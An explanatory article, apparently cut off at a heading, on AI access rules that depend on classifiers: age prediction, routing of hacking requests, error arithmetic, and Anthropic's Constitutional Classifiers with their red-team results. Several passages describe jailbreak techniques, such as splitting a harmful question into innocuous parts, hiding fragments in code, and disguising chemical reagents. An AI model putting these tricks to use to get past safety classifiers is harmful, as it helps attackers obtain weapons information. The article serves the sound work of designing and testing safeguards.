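# AI permissions that depend on a classifier's judgement of the user or the request, and what happens when the classifier is wrong

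## How a classifier comes to decide what an AI will do

Companies that run AI services often use a classifier to decide which capabilities are available to a given user or request. A classifier is software that assigns a person or a piece of content to a category, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A rule that ties a permission to that category is a classifier-conditioned rule, and the protection it offers depends on how often the classifier is right.

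ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, predicts from an account's activity whether the user is under 18. If it predicts that they are, it moves the account to a version for teenagers with less graphic violence and less romantic roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, this can happen even to someone who gave a date of birth at sign-up.

Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. A request that resembles offensive hacking, such as one to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The user sees a notice of the switch, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls a fallback.

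### The parts of the rule

The signals, written x, are all the information the classifier receives. For ChatGPT's age prediction, they include the general topics a user talks about, the times of day the account is active and how long it has existed. Fable 5's classifiers read everything that reaches the model, including the user's message, files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

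From the signals the classifier computes a score, s(x). The operator chooses a threshold, t, and the comparison gives the category:

category = A if s(x) ≥ t, and B if s(x) < t

Each category then carries a permission, such as full access, a weaker model or a refusal.

Age checks based on a photograph are a good example because the score and the threshold are both ages. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The signals are the pixels of one photograph, and the score is an estimated age. The threshold is a "challenge age", which operators usually set well above the legal limit; 25 is common for a limit of 18. Anyone with an estimate of 25 or more goes through, and anyone with a lower one has to prove their age in another way. The seven-year gap allows for errors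 in the estimate. A 17-year-old with an estimate of 23 still has to show a document, but a 17-year-old with an estimate of 26 gets through without one.

An operator can change one part without changing the others. Anthropic set the boundary of its hacking classifiers more cautiously for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. An operator can also change the permission, which changes the consequences of a mistake. On Claude Opus 5, a related model, a request that the classifiers flag as offensive hacking goes to a weaker model. An apparent attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A harmless user whom the classifier misjudges therefore gets a somewhat worse answer in the first case and none in the second.

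### Predictions and checked facts

Unlike a classifier, a password check has a definite result, because the string either matches or doesn't. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a password as a secret string of characters that authenticates the identity a person claims. It also describes an "unforgeable ticket", whose holder needs no further proof of being entitled to the object named on it. A similar modern design is the signed credential, a digital statement (that someone holds a biosafety certificate, say) with a cryptographic signature that ties it to its issuer. Checks on tickets and signed credentials also have definite results, so none of these designs has a threshold for the operator to tune.

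Checking facts can still let the wrong person in, but mostly when someone steals a password, lends an account or forges a document. A classifier also misjudges people who have done nothing wrong, because its signals are only loosely connected to the property that matters. For example, it may mistake an adult for a teenager because they use a chatbot at the hours teenagers do, as many adults do.

A prediction is also less stable than a correct password, which works until someone changes it. OpenAI predicts every user's age and tells users that the prediction can change over time, so an account that had the adult version last month may move to the teenage one. Adults who want to contest the prediction or avoid it can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, after which OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account.

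Age prediction and age verification overlap. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a government identity document, a live selfie or both. A document shows a date of birth, but verification by selfie alone is itself an estimate, made from the user's face instead of their behaviour. A date of birth that a user types at sign-up is an unchecked claim, which is presumably why OpenAI lets the prediction override it.

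### Rules about users and rules about inputs

ChatGPT's age rule is a user rule. It puts a person or an account into a category, which then applies to whatever that account does. Fable 5's hacking rule is an input rule, which categorizes one request and the material that comes with it. The two kinds of rule differ in what they categorize, but their signals can overlap, since ChatGPT infers age partly from what people talk about.

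When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, automated monitors looked for suspicious hacking activity and sent high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access to the newer model by joining a programme that verified their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that the programme might not suit everyone and said the company planned to move, in most cases, from account-level checks to request-level ones. This would limit the effect of a mistake to the request itself, whereas under an account-level check one misread session can leave a programmer with the older model for unrelated work.

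A classifier can also lack the context it needs to recognise a harmful request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how an attacker can break a plainly harmful question, such as how to alter a virus to evade the immune system, into a series of mundane ones. A classifier that judges each question separately may not flag any of them.

Wybitul argues more broadly that, for many requests, the text alone is not enough to decide whether the AI should answer. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus harder to stop could ask the same question, word for word, about which features of its surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is a dual-use request, one that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and judging it requires knowing who is asking and why. The system could look for clues in the conversation, but the user supplies those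 clues, and an attacker can invent a laboratory and a job title in a sentence.

This is a reason to combine the two kinds of rule, as Wybitul proposes. A classifier first assigns the model's output to a content category, and the system then checks whether the user holds the credential that category requires. Moderately risky biology might require an identity check, and the riskiest a biosafety certificate. Wybitul offers this as a high-level design and has not tested it. The system would check the user's credentials instead of guessing about the user, but it would still rely on the classifier's guess about the content. If the classifier fails to recognise risky virology, the system won't ask for the certificate.

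Anthropic sees much the same problem in penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. It says the legitimate and criminal versions differ in who does the work and under what authorisation, and it expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are acting properly.

OpenAI already runs a combined system for security work, called Daybreak. How often a model refuses requests depends on the access tier OpenAI has approved for the account, which model it is, and whether the user or organisation has switched on a particular setting. Individual applicants must verify their identity and register a physical security key, but approval is still not automatic. On the newer models, an approved user who leaves the setting off generally gets the same refusals as everyone else.

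### Wrong grants and wrong denials

Every user or request has a true category as well as the one the classifier assigns. Setting one against the other gives four outcomes.

| True category | Classifier assigns "restrict" | Classifier assigns "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Operator means to restrict (a 15-year-old; a request for ransomware) | Correct denial | **Wrong grant** |
| Operator means to allow (a 35-year-old; a request to debug a web page) | **Wrong denial** | Correct grant |

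Statisticians usually call the two errors false positives and false negatives. These terms cause confusion in this field because a "positive" is whatever the classifier is meant to detect. Anthropic's hacking classifiers are meant to detect danger, so Anthropic uses "false positives" for harmless requests that they blocked. The software that Hanaoka and colleagues test is meant to detect people who are old enough, so their false positive is an under-age person who is wrongly let in because their estimated age is at or above the challenge age.

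If a filter for harmful requests has a false positive rate of 1 percent, it blocks 1 harmless request in 100, which is a nuisance. In an age check, as NIST uses the term, the same rate means that 1 minor in 100 is admitted, which is a failure of protection. ChatGPT's age prediction reverses the NIST usage because it looks for minors, so its false positive would be an adult placed in the teenage version.

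The terms "wrong grant" and "wrong denial" avoid the problem because they describe what happens to access, so they mean the same thing whether the rule is "block if dangerous" or "allow if adult". A wrong grant gives access to a user or request the operator meant to restrict. A wrong denial withholds access from a user or request the operator meant to allow. Wrong denials include partial losses, such as a weaker model or a narrower range of topics, as well as outright refusals.

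A person can be wrongly denied even when the score is accurate. If the challenge age is 25 and the software correctly estimates that someone is 22, that person still has to produce a document. Hanaoka and colleagues considered discounting such cases, on the view that people between the legal limit and the challenge age should expect some inconvenience. They decided against it, reasoning that the challenge exists only because the technology is imperfect. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it would prefer to allow, as a safety margin, and it likewise counts the harmless ones as false positives.

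The harm done by wrongly granting access depends partly on who is trying to get in. Hanaoka and colleagues' measure of "ineffectiveness" therefore weights each age by its share of the population and by how likely people of that age are to attempt the check. For illustration, they assume that 60 percent of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1 percent of 13-year-olds, so a mistake about a 17-year-old counts for far more. These numbers are admittedly ad hoc, and the researchers expect local analysts to replace them. A matching measure, "inconvenience", averages wrong denials over everyone at or above the legal age.

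The table relies on there being a true category, as there is with age, where a person either has turned 18 or hasn't. For a dual-use request, the true category may depend on a stranger's intentions, and even a careful human reader with the full text might not be able to tell which row the request belongs in.

### When the classifier cannot decide

Sometimes the classifier produces no usable answer. For each face-analysis program, NIST records a "failure to process" rate, the share of images for which the program could not calculate an age. In other cases, the classifier produces a score based on very little information, or one so close to the threshold that it hardly favours either category. The operator still needs a policy for these cases, which can either apply the restriction (fail-safe) or grant access (fail-open).

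An age classifier has almost no activity to judge by when an account is only an hour old. A fail-safe rule gives such an account the teenage restrictions, which wrongly denies a 40-year-old the adult version until she proves her age. A fail-open rule gives it the adult version, even though the owner may be 14. Neither rule reduces the uncertainty, but the choice between them determines who bears the consequences. OpenAI chose a fail-safe rule for ChatGPT. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it commits to defaulting to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

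Computer-security engineers have preferred fail-safe designs for half a century, in part because people who lose access by mistake tend to notice and complain, while people who gain it by mistake have little reason to report it. Mistakenly granted access can therefore go unnoticed through months of normal use. The preference is easy to defend when a restriction causes little inconvenience and the user can lift it quickly, but harder to defend when the user is a security team that needs an answer during an attack.

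An operator can also have uncertain cases reviewed further. Wybitul suggests that when the classifier's confidence is low, the model might write its response while the system keeps a more detailed log and runs an additional safety review before the user sees anything. This review delays the response, and it will be no better able to decide than the first classifier unless it has information the classifier lacked.

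## The arithmetic of errors: rare dangers, thresholds and repeated attempts

Two rates describe how well a classifier finds harmful requests. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The chance that a flagged request is harmful depends on both rates and on the base rate, b, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. When harmful requests are rare, that chance can be low even if d is high and f is low.

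### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives N requests. Of these, bN are harmful, and the classifier flags d × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f × (1 − b)N of those. N cancels, which leaves Bayes' theorem:

share of flags that are correct = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier detects 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it catches 9.5 harmful requests, misses 0.5, and flags about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones. If the service blocks everything flagged, only 9.5 of about 510 blocks are correct, or 1.9 percent. The other 98 percent are wrong denials, even though the classifier misjudges only 1 harmless request in 2,000.

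A flag from this classifier is strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by d/f, which is 1,900. But the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 53.

Even if the classifier caught all 10 harmful requests, the share of blocks that were correct would rise only from 1.9 to 2.0 percent. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 16 percent, and for half of all blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a system that allowed every request would be right about 99.999 percent of the time, compared with about 99.95 percent for this classifier.

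Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even with perfect detection, only two-thirds of alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2 percent at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Lowering the detection rate mattered much less. With 70 percent detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58 percent of alarms would still be genuine.

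Axelsson worried about the security officer who has to read the alarms. Drawing on research in power stations and paper mills, he argued that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. A rule that depends on a classifier can avoid that problem by acting on every flag automatically, but then users suffer the consequences of the false ones. If the company sends flags to human reviewers instead, they face the same problem as the officer, because they would have to read about 54 conversations to find each harmful one.

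When the category is common, most of a classifier's restrictions can be correct even if it wrongly restricts many people. Suppose that 100,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, and that an age classifier flags 90 percent of minors and 5 percent of adults. It restricts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so two-thirds of its restrictions are correct, even though its false-alarm rate is a hundred times that of the request classifier.

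The base rate also affects what a score means. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it learns to give accurate probabilities for that mixture. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the correction for using the classifier on a different mixture. In traffic with 1 harmful request in 100,000, a score of 0.99 corresponds to about a 0.1 percent probability that the request is harmful. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests in use each resemble their counterparts in training. That assumption fails for harmful requests when attackers change their wording.

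### What each error costs

Whether it makes sense to block 500 harmless requests in order to stop 9.5 harmful ones depends on the cost of each error. Let D be the cost of a wrong denial, G the cost of a wrong grant, and p the probability that a particular request is harmful. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, since the block is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of pG. Blocking is cheaper when pG is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

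block if p > D / (D + G)

If the two errors cause equal losses, the threshold is 50 percent. If a wrong grant causes 99 times the loss of a wrong denial, the threshold is 1 percent, and the service should block a request that is 98 percent likely to be harmless. Elkan's general principle is that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss, even if it means acting as though the less probable category were true. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

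In the example of 1,000,000 requests, if each wrong denial costs $5 in lost time, the 500 mistaken blocks cost $2,500. If each harmful request would do $100 of damage, the blocks prevent only $950 of damage and are not worth making. If each would do $10 million of damage, they prevent $95 million. Blocking breaks even when a wrong grant costs about 53 times as much as a wrong denial.

That calculation treats the flagged requests as one group, but the least suspicious of them are much less likely to be harmful than the average. Suppose the company lowers its threshold, which raises the detection rate from 95 to 98 percent and the false alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. The change stops another 0.3 harmful requests and blocks another 4,500 harmless ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong grant does at least 15,000 times as much harm as a wrong denial. A company that believes this may deliberately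 choose the lower threshold as a safety margin.

Different products need different balances between wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) describes two examples from Google. When someone asks to recover a lost account, letting in a hacker is unacceptable, so the classifier should lean towards refusing, even though it will turn away some real owners. Gmail users mind losing an important message more than deleting an occasional piece of spam. Google therefore tuned the spam filter to misfile only 0.05 percent of good mail, accepting that 0.1 percent of spam would get through.

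Google can observe how people react to misfiled mail, but the harm from a wrong grant is much harder to estimate when the feared result is a rare catastrophe. Most people who get a harmful answer will not carry out an attack, and some who do could have found the same information elsewhere. G is therefore the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that the answer leads to one that would not otherwise have happened.

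For an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, G is $100,000 if that chance is 1 in 10,000, and with D at $5 the threshold is 0.005 percent. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, G is $100 and the threshold is 4.8 percent. The flagged requests in the example, at 1.9 percent, are far above the first threshold and well below the second. Two careful people could disagree about that chance by a factor of a thousand, and too few such attacks are on record to show which of them is closer.

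A single pair of costs is also too crude for a service that handles many kinds of request. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because the refusal may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2 percent. By the same reasoning, requests about phishing emails and pathogens should have different thresholds. Elkan's notice *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes work with Zadrozny on the common case where a system must estimate both the probabilities and the costs.

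Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A programmer's lost hour can count as a cost of blocking or as a benefit of allowing, but counting it as both doubles D. Even when the accounting is consistent, the threshold depends on whose costs it includes. Wrong denials fall on customers, who may leave, while much of the damage from a wrong grant may fall on strangers. A company that counts only its own losses can therefore arrive at a different threshold from a regulator using the same probabilities.

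### Repeated attempts

Detection rates usually describe single requests, but someone who fails once can try again. If a classifier misses a share m of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a 5 percent miss rate, that is 14 percent after 3 attempts, 64 percent after 20 and 90 percent after 45.

At the other extreme, the errors may be perfectly correlated, so the classifier either misses all of an attacker's attempts or catches them all. Twenty attempts then give the attacker the same 5 percent chance of getting through as one. This happens when an attacker resubmits identical text to a classifier that always gives the same text the same score. Changing the words, or retaking a selfie in different light, makes the attempts more independent.

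Real cases usually lie in between. If 3 percent of attackers have a request that the classifier always misses, and the others each have about a 2.1 percent chance of success per attempt, the average miss rate on a first attempt is still 5 percent. After 20 attempts, however, 36 percent of attackers have succeeded. A test that tries each harmful request once can't distinguish this case from the other two. To learn how persistence affects the rule, the tester has to repeat the attempts as an attacker would. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed even more often than the figure for independent attempts suggests.

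A company can limit attempts by closing an account at the first flag. This would bring the attacker's chance back down to 5 percent per account, since the first attempt would have to succeed. But in the example of 1,000,000 requests, 98 percent of flags fall on harmless requests, so nearly all closed accounts would belong to innocent people. The limit also does little to stop an attacker who can easily open new accounts.

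Wrong denials accumulate in the same way. Someone who makes 50 requests a day for 200 working days makes 10,000 in a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, they can expect five mistaken blocks. If the errors are independent, almost everyone with that workload will be wrongly blocked at least once. If the errors are correlated with the kind of work people do, most users will never be wrongly blocked, but a few will be blocked often.

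### Several safeguards in a row

A company can add a second classifier to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 5 percent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 0.25 percent get past both. If the second classifier misses 60 percent of the harmful requests that got past the first, the combined miss rate is 3 percent. If the two miss exactly the same requests, the combined rate stays at 5 percent.

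The company also has to decide whether one flag is enough to block a request. The table shows the results when two classifiers like the one above check the same 1,000,000 requests.

| Rule | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.5 | 500 |
| Block if either flags, independent errors | 0.025 | 1,000 |
| Block only if both flag, independent errors | 0.975 | 0.25 |
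| Either rule, perfectly correlated errors | 0.5 | 500 |

If two classifiers make independent errors, blocking a request when either one flags it nearly eliminates wrong grants but doubles wrong denials. Blocking only when both flag it nearly eliminates wrong denials but almost doubles wrong grants. These gains depend on the errors being independent, and research on large language models, which companies increasingly use as classifiers, gives little reason to assume they are.

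*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did accurate models from different companies. This suggests that better classifiers may not be more independent.

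For a pair of safeguards, what matters is how often the second model fails when the first one does, and matching wrong answers don't show this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. The study compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Consulting all three models added only a little to consulting one.

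Majority voting can do worse than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best model 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A safety rule that blocks a request when any one of 15 models flags it might similarly miss few dangers, but it would also block whenever any one of them raised a false alarm.

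High confidence does not rule out shared errors. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, and that both were confident in them. None of these studies tested safety classifiers, so their figures can't be used directly in the table. But the studies do give a company reason to measure how often its second safeguard catches what the first one missed, instead of multiplying the two miss rates together.

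Correlated errors can also lead several services to refuse the same harmless user. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent received none. Rival AI services with similar classifiers might likewise refuse the same legitimate researcher, in which case switching provider would do little to fix a wrong denial.

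### Averages that hide a group

An overall false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose that 10,000 of the 1,000,000 requests come from security professionals, and that 400 of the 500 false alarms fall on them. Their false-alarm rate is 4 percent, while everyone else's is about 0.01 percent. A professional who makes 50 requests a day would have two of them wrongly blocked on an average day.

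An average detection rate can hide the same kind of difference. A classifier might catch 99 percent of familiar attacks and 42 percent of new ones. If 93 percent of the attacks in a test are familiar, the classifier catches 95 percent overall. Attackers who notice the weakness will shift to the new kind, and the average will fall even if the classifier doesn't change.

Axelsson describes an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply for kinds of attack that were new to the detectors. False-alarm rates did not rise correspondingly, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks and not the ordinary traffic. A false-alarm rate measured on familiar, harmless activity may therefore underestimate how often people are flagged for doing something harmless but unusual.

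The remedy is to report both error rates for each group that might differ, such as speakers of a particular language or members of a profession. This is difficult for small groups. If a tester tries 200 harmless requests from one group and sees no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent, which is 30 times the average in the example. The test has to include enough cases from the group itself, because even a very large sample of everyone else doesn't help.

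### Asking for more evidence

Besides allowing or blocking, the service can withhold the decision and ask for more evidence, as an age check does when it asks someone who looks young for a document. Researchers call this a reject option, meaning that the classifier rejects the case as too uncertain to decide, not that it rejects the user.

C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher, worked out the best way to use this option for machines that read printed characters. His 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), sets a threshold t equal to the penalty for withholding a decision, on a scale where a correct decision scores 0 and an error scores 1. The machine accepts the most probable category only if its probability is at least 1 − t. If t is 0.2, the machine decides when one category is at least 80 percent likely and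 otherwise passes the case on for rescanning or human inspection.

Withholding decisions also gives up some that would have been correct. At Chow's threshold, a borderline case has a probability t of being an error. If t is 0.2, withholding five more borderline cases removes, on average, one error and four correct decisions. As the remaining errors become rarer, removing each one requires withholding more decisions.

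Chow's rule treats all errors as equally costly, but the same reasoning works when they are not. Let R be the cost of asking for more evidence, and assume for now that the evidence always settles the matter. Allowing a request is cheaper than asking when pG is less than R, and blocking is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)D is less than R. The service therefore has two thresholds:

allow if p < R / G; block if p > 1 − R / D; otherwise ask

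With D at $5, G at $1,000 and R at $1, the service allows requests below 0.1 percent, blocks those above 80 percent and asks about the rest. If it couldn't ask, it would have to block everything above 0.5 percent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with two categories, Chow's version of the rule is equivalent to combining two ordinary classifiers with different cost-based thresholds.

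Both versions rely on accurate probabilities. A classifier that is confidently wrong will not trigger a request for help. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for withholding a decision. One is ambiguity, where the classifier can't separate the categories, sometimes because the signals lack the information needed to do so. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker would word a virology question identically, more training on similar questions won't help. The other is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier may give a novel case a confident score, so the service may need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

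The new evidence also has to be of a different kind from the old. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) shows that the probability of error falls exponentially as observations accumulate, provided the observations are independent within each category. In the example of 1,000,000 requests, a second, independent flag from an equally good classifier would raise the probability of harm from 1.9 percent to about 97 percent, whereas a second flag triggered by the same phrase as the first would hardly raise it.

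Waiting can provide some of that evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting works better for an account that might be compromised than for a request for dangerous instructions, where a single answer may be all the attacker needs.

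Evidence does not always separate legitimate users from attackers, because some legitimate users have no suitable document or won't hand one over, and some attackers borrow or forge one. Suppose the service asks for evidence about all of the roughly 510 flagged requests, 10 percent of the harmless users give up, and 20 percent of the harmful ones pass the check. Wrong denials then fall from 500 to 50, while wrong grants rise from 0.5 to 2.4.

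Asking is then the best choice if a wrong grant does between about 7 and 237 times as much harm as a wrong denial, ignoring the burden of the check. Below that range, the service does better to allow the flagged requests, and above it, to block them outright. An easier check would lead fewer legitimate users to give up, and one that is harder to forge would make asking worthwhile for requests that are more dangerous.

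## Classifiers that judge what a request is

The best-documented classifiers of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests and responses that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic published the first version in January 2025 and a successor in January 2026. Both work alongside a Claude model that already refuses most such requests because of its training.

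That training fails against some jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a response the safeguards should have blocked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful requests. They reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use.

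### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and allowed content. In the published chemical-weapons version, the forbidden list covers how to acquire, produce, formulate and deliver the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The allowed list includes school chemistry, common medicines, cleaning products and batteries.

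The allowed list also contains ransomware, counterfeit money and other plainly harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons. The classifier has to learn to ignore these and leave them to other safeguards. A "harmless" label means only that the request isn't about chemical weapons.

To turn the rules into training data, the researchers gave them to a language model that had not been trained to refuse. The model wrote requests on every topic in both lists, along with harmful and harmless responses. A second model removed accidental refusals. The researchers then created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting the existing ones in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless material from contractors and trained smaller Claude models on the result.

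If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases. The allowed list mattered as much as the forbidden one. Examples generated from it improved the detection of jailbreaks by more than 40 percent, probably because they helped the classifier distinguish allowed requests from forbidden ones. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons work needs a high threshold to limit false alarms, which lets more attacks through.

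### Checking the request, then the response

The 2025 system had two classifiers. The first, the input classifier, checked the user's side of the exchange before the model answered. It was instructed to flag conversations in which the user sought information useful for chemical weapons. It also had to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private language, whatever the message said, and anything too garbled to understand, because a coded answer might otherwise get past the second classifier. This safety margin was part of the category's definition, so someone setting up a harmless code-breaking puzzle could be wrongly denied even when the classifier followed its instructions perfectly.

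The output classifier checks the response while the chatbot is still writing it. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a check at the end would come too late. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the response.

One high score from the classifier is enough to end a response, and later low scores can't restart it. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by first using the classifier's separate prediction at each token, then gradually switching to its highest prediction so far.

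Stopping a response midway also leaves the user with the text already shown. To measure this, the researchers ran 10,000 jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7 percent of them. In 117 cases, the text before the cut-off already contained harmful information. A programming error caused a worse leak during an earlier trial, when participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error.

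### The 2025 results

The published results came from two systems. The first was a prototype built for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their forbidden questions. After 4,700 hours, by the researchers' central estimate, nobody had extracted answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

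The best-known figures are for the second system, which had a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. The researchers generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons by combining known tricks, and discarded any that failed on a model without safety training. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, gives the results for 10,000 of these prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

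The 4.4 percent is a success rate per prompt, for attacks that software had assembled in advance. A public demonstration in February 2025 was a better test against persistent attackers. The 339 participants who got past at least one of its eight questions made more than 300,000 attempts. The system held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, since they got automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic made no repairs during the demonstration.

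However, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the second system's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of Claude alone. The difference is about 19 conversations, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect on people who ask about chemistry was also larger than the average. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots, Claude alone refused 3.6 percent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. The classifiers blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching as many attacks, which suggests that the smaller ones didn't know enough chemistry to tell advanced work from dangerous work.

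### Reading both sides together

Further testing exposed a weakness in the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the separate checking of inputs and outputs. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a long file of code and ask the model to reassemble and answer it. The input classifier finds only fragments. An attacker can also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier then receives something like a recipe, without the earlier message that explains the substitution.

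Such tricks often make the model's answers worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the gap between the two lower scores suggested that attackers could find other disguises that do less damage to the answers.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the request that led to it. It first assesses the request alone and then, as the model writes, evaluates each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. For example, a recipe that looks innocent by itself becomes suspicious if an earlier message assigned secret meanings to the ingredients.

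To compare the designs, the researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt was about half as high with the exchange classifier, which cost 50 percent more to run because a larger model had to check every response.

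### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e, the average cost is

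c₁ + e × c₂

In this version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second to run on the same traffic. It escalated about 10 percent of traffic to the second, so the first classifier accounted for roughly 77 percent of the total cost. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

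The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because users don't see the escalation. But if it fails to escalate a harmful exchange, the better classifier never receives it. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cascade for GPT-5 first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second stage that uses more compute judges it. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead.

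### Using the model's internal activations

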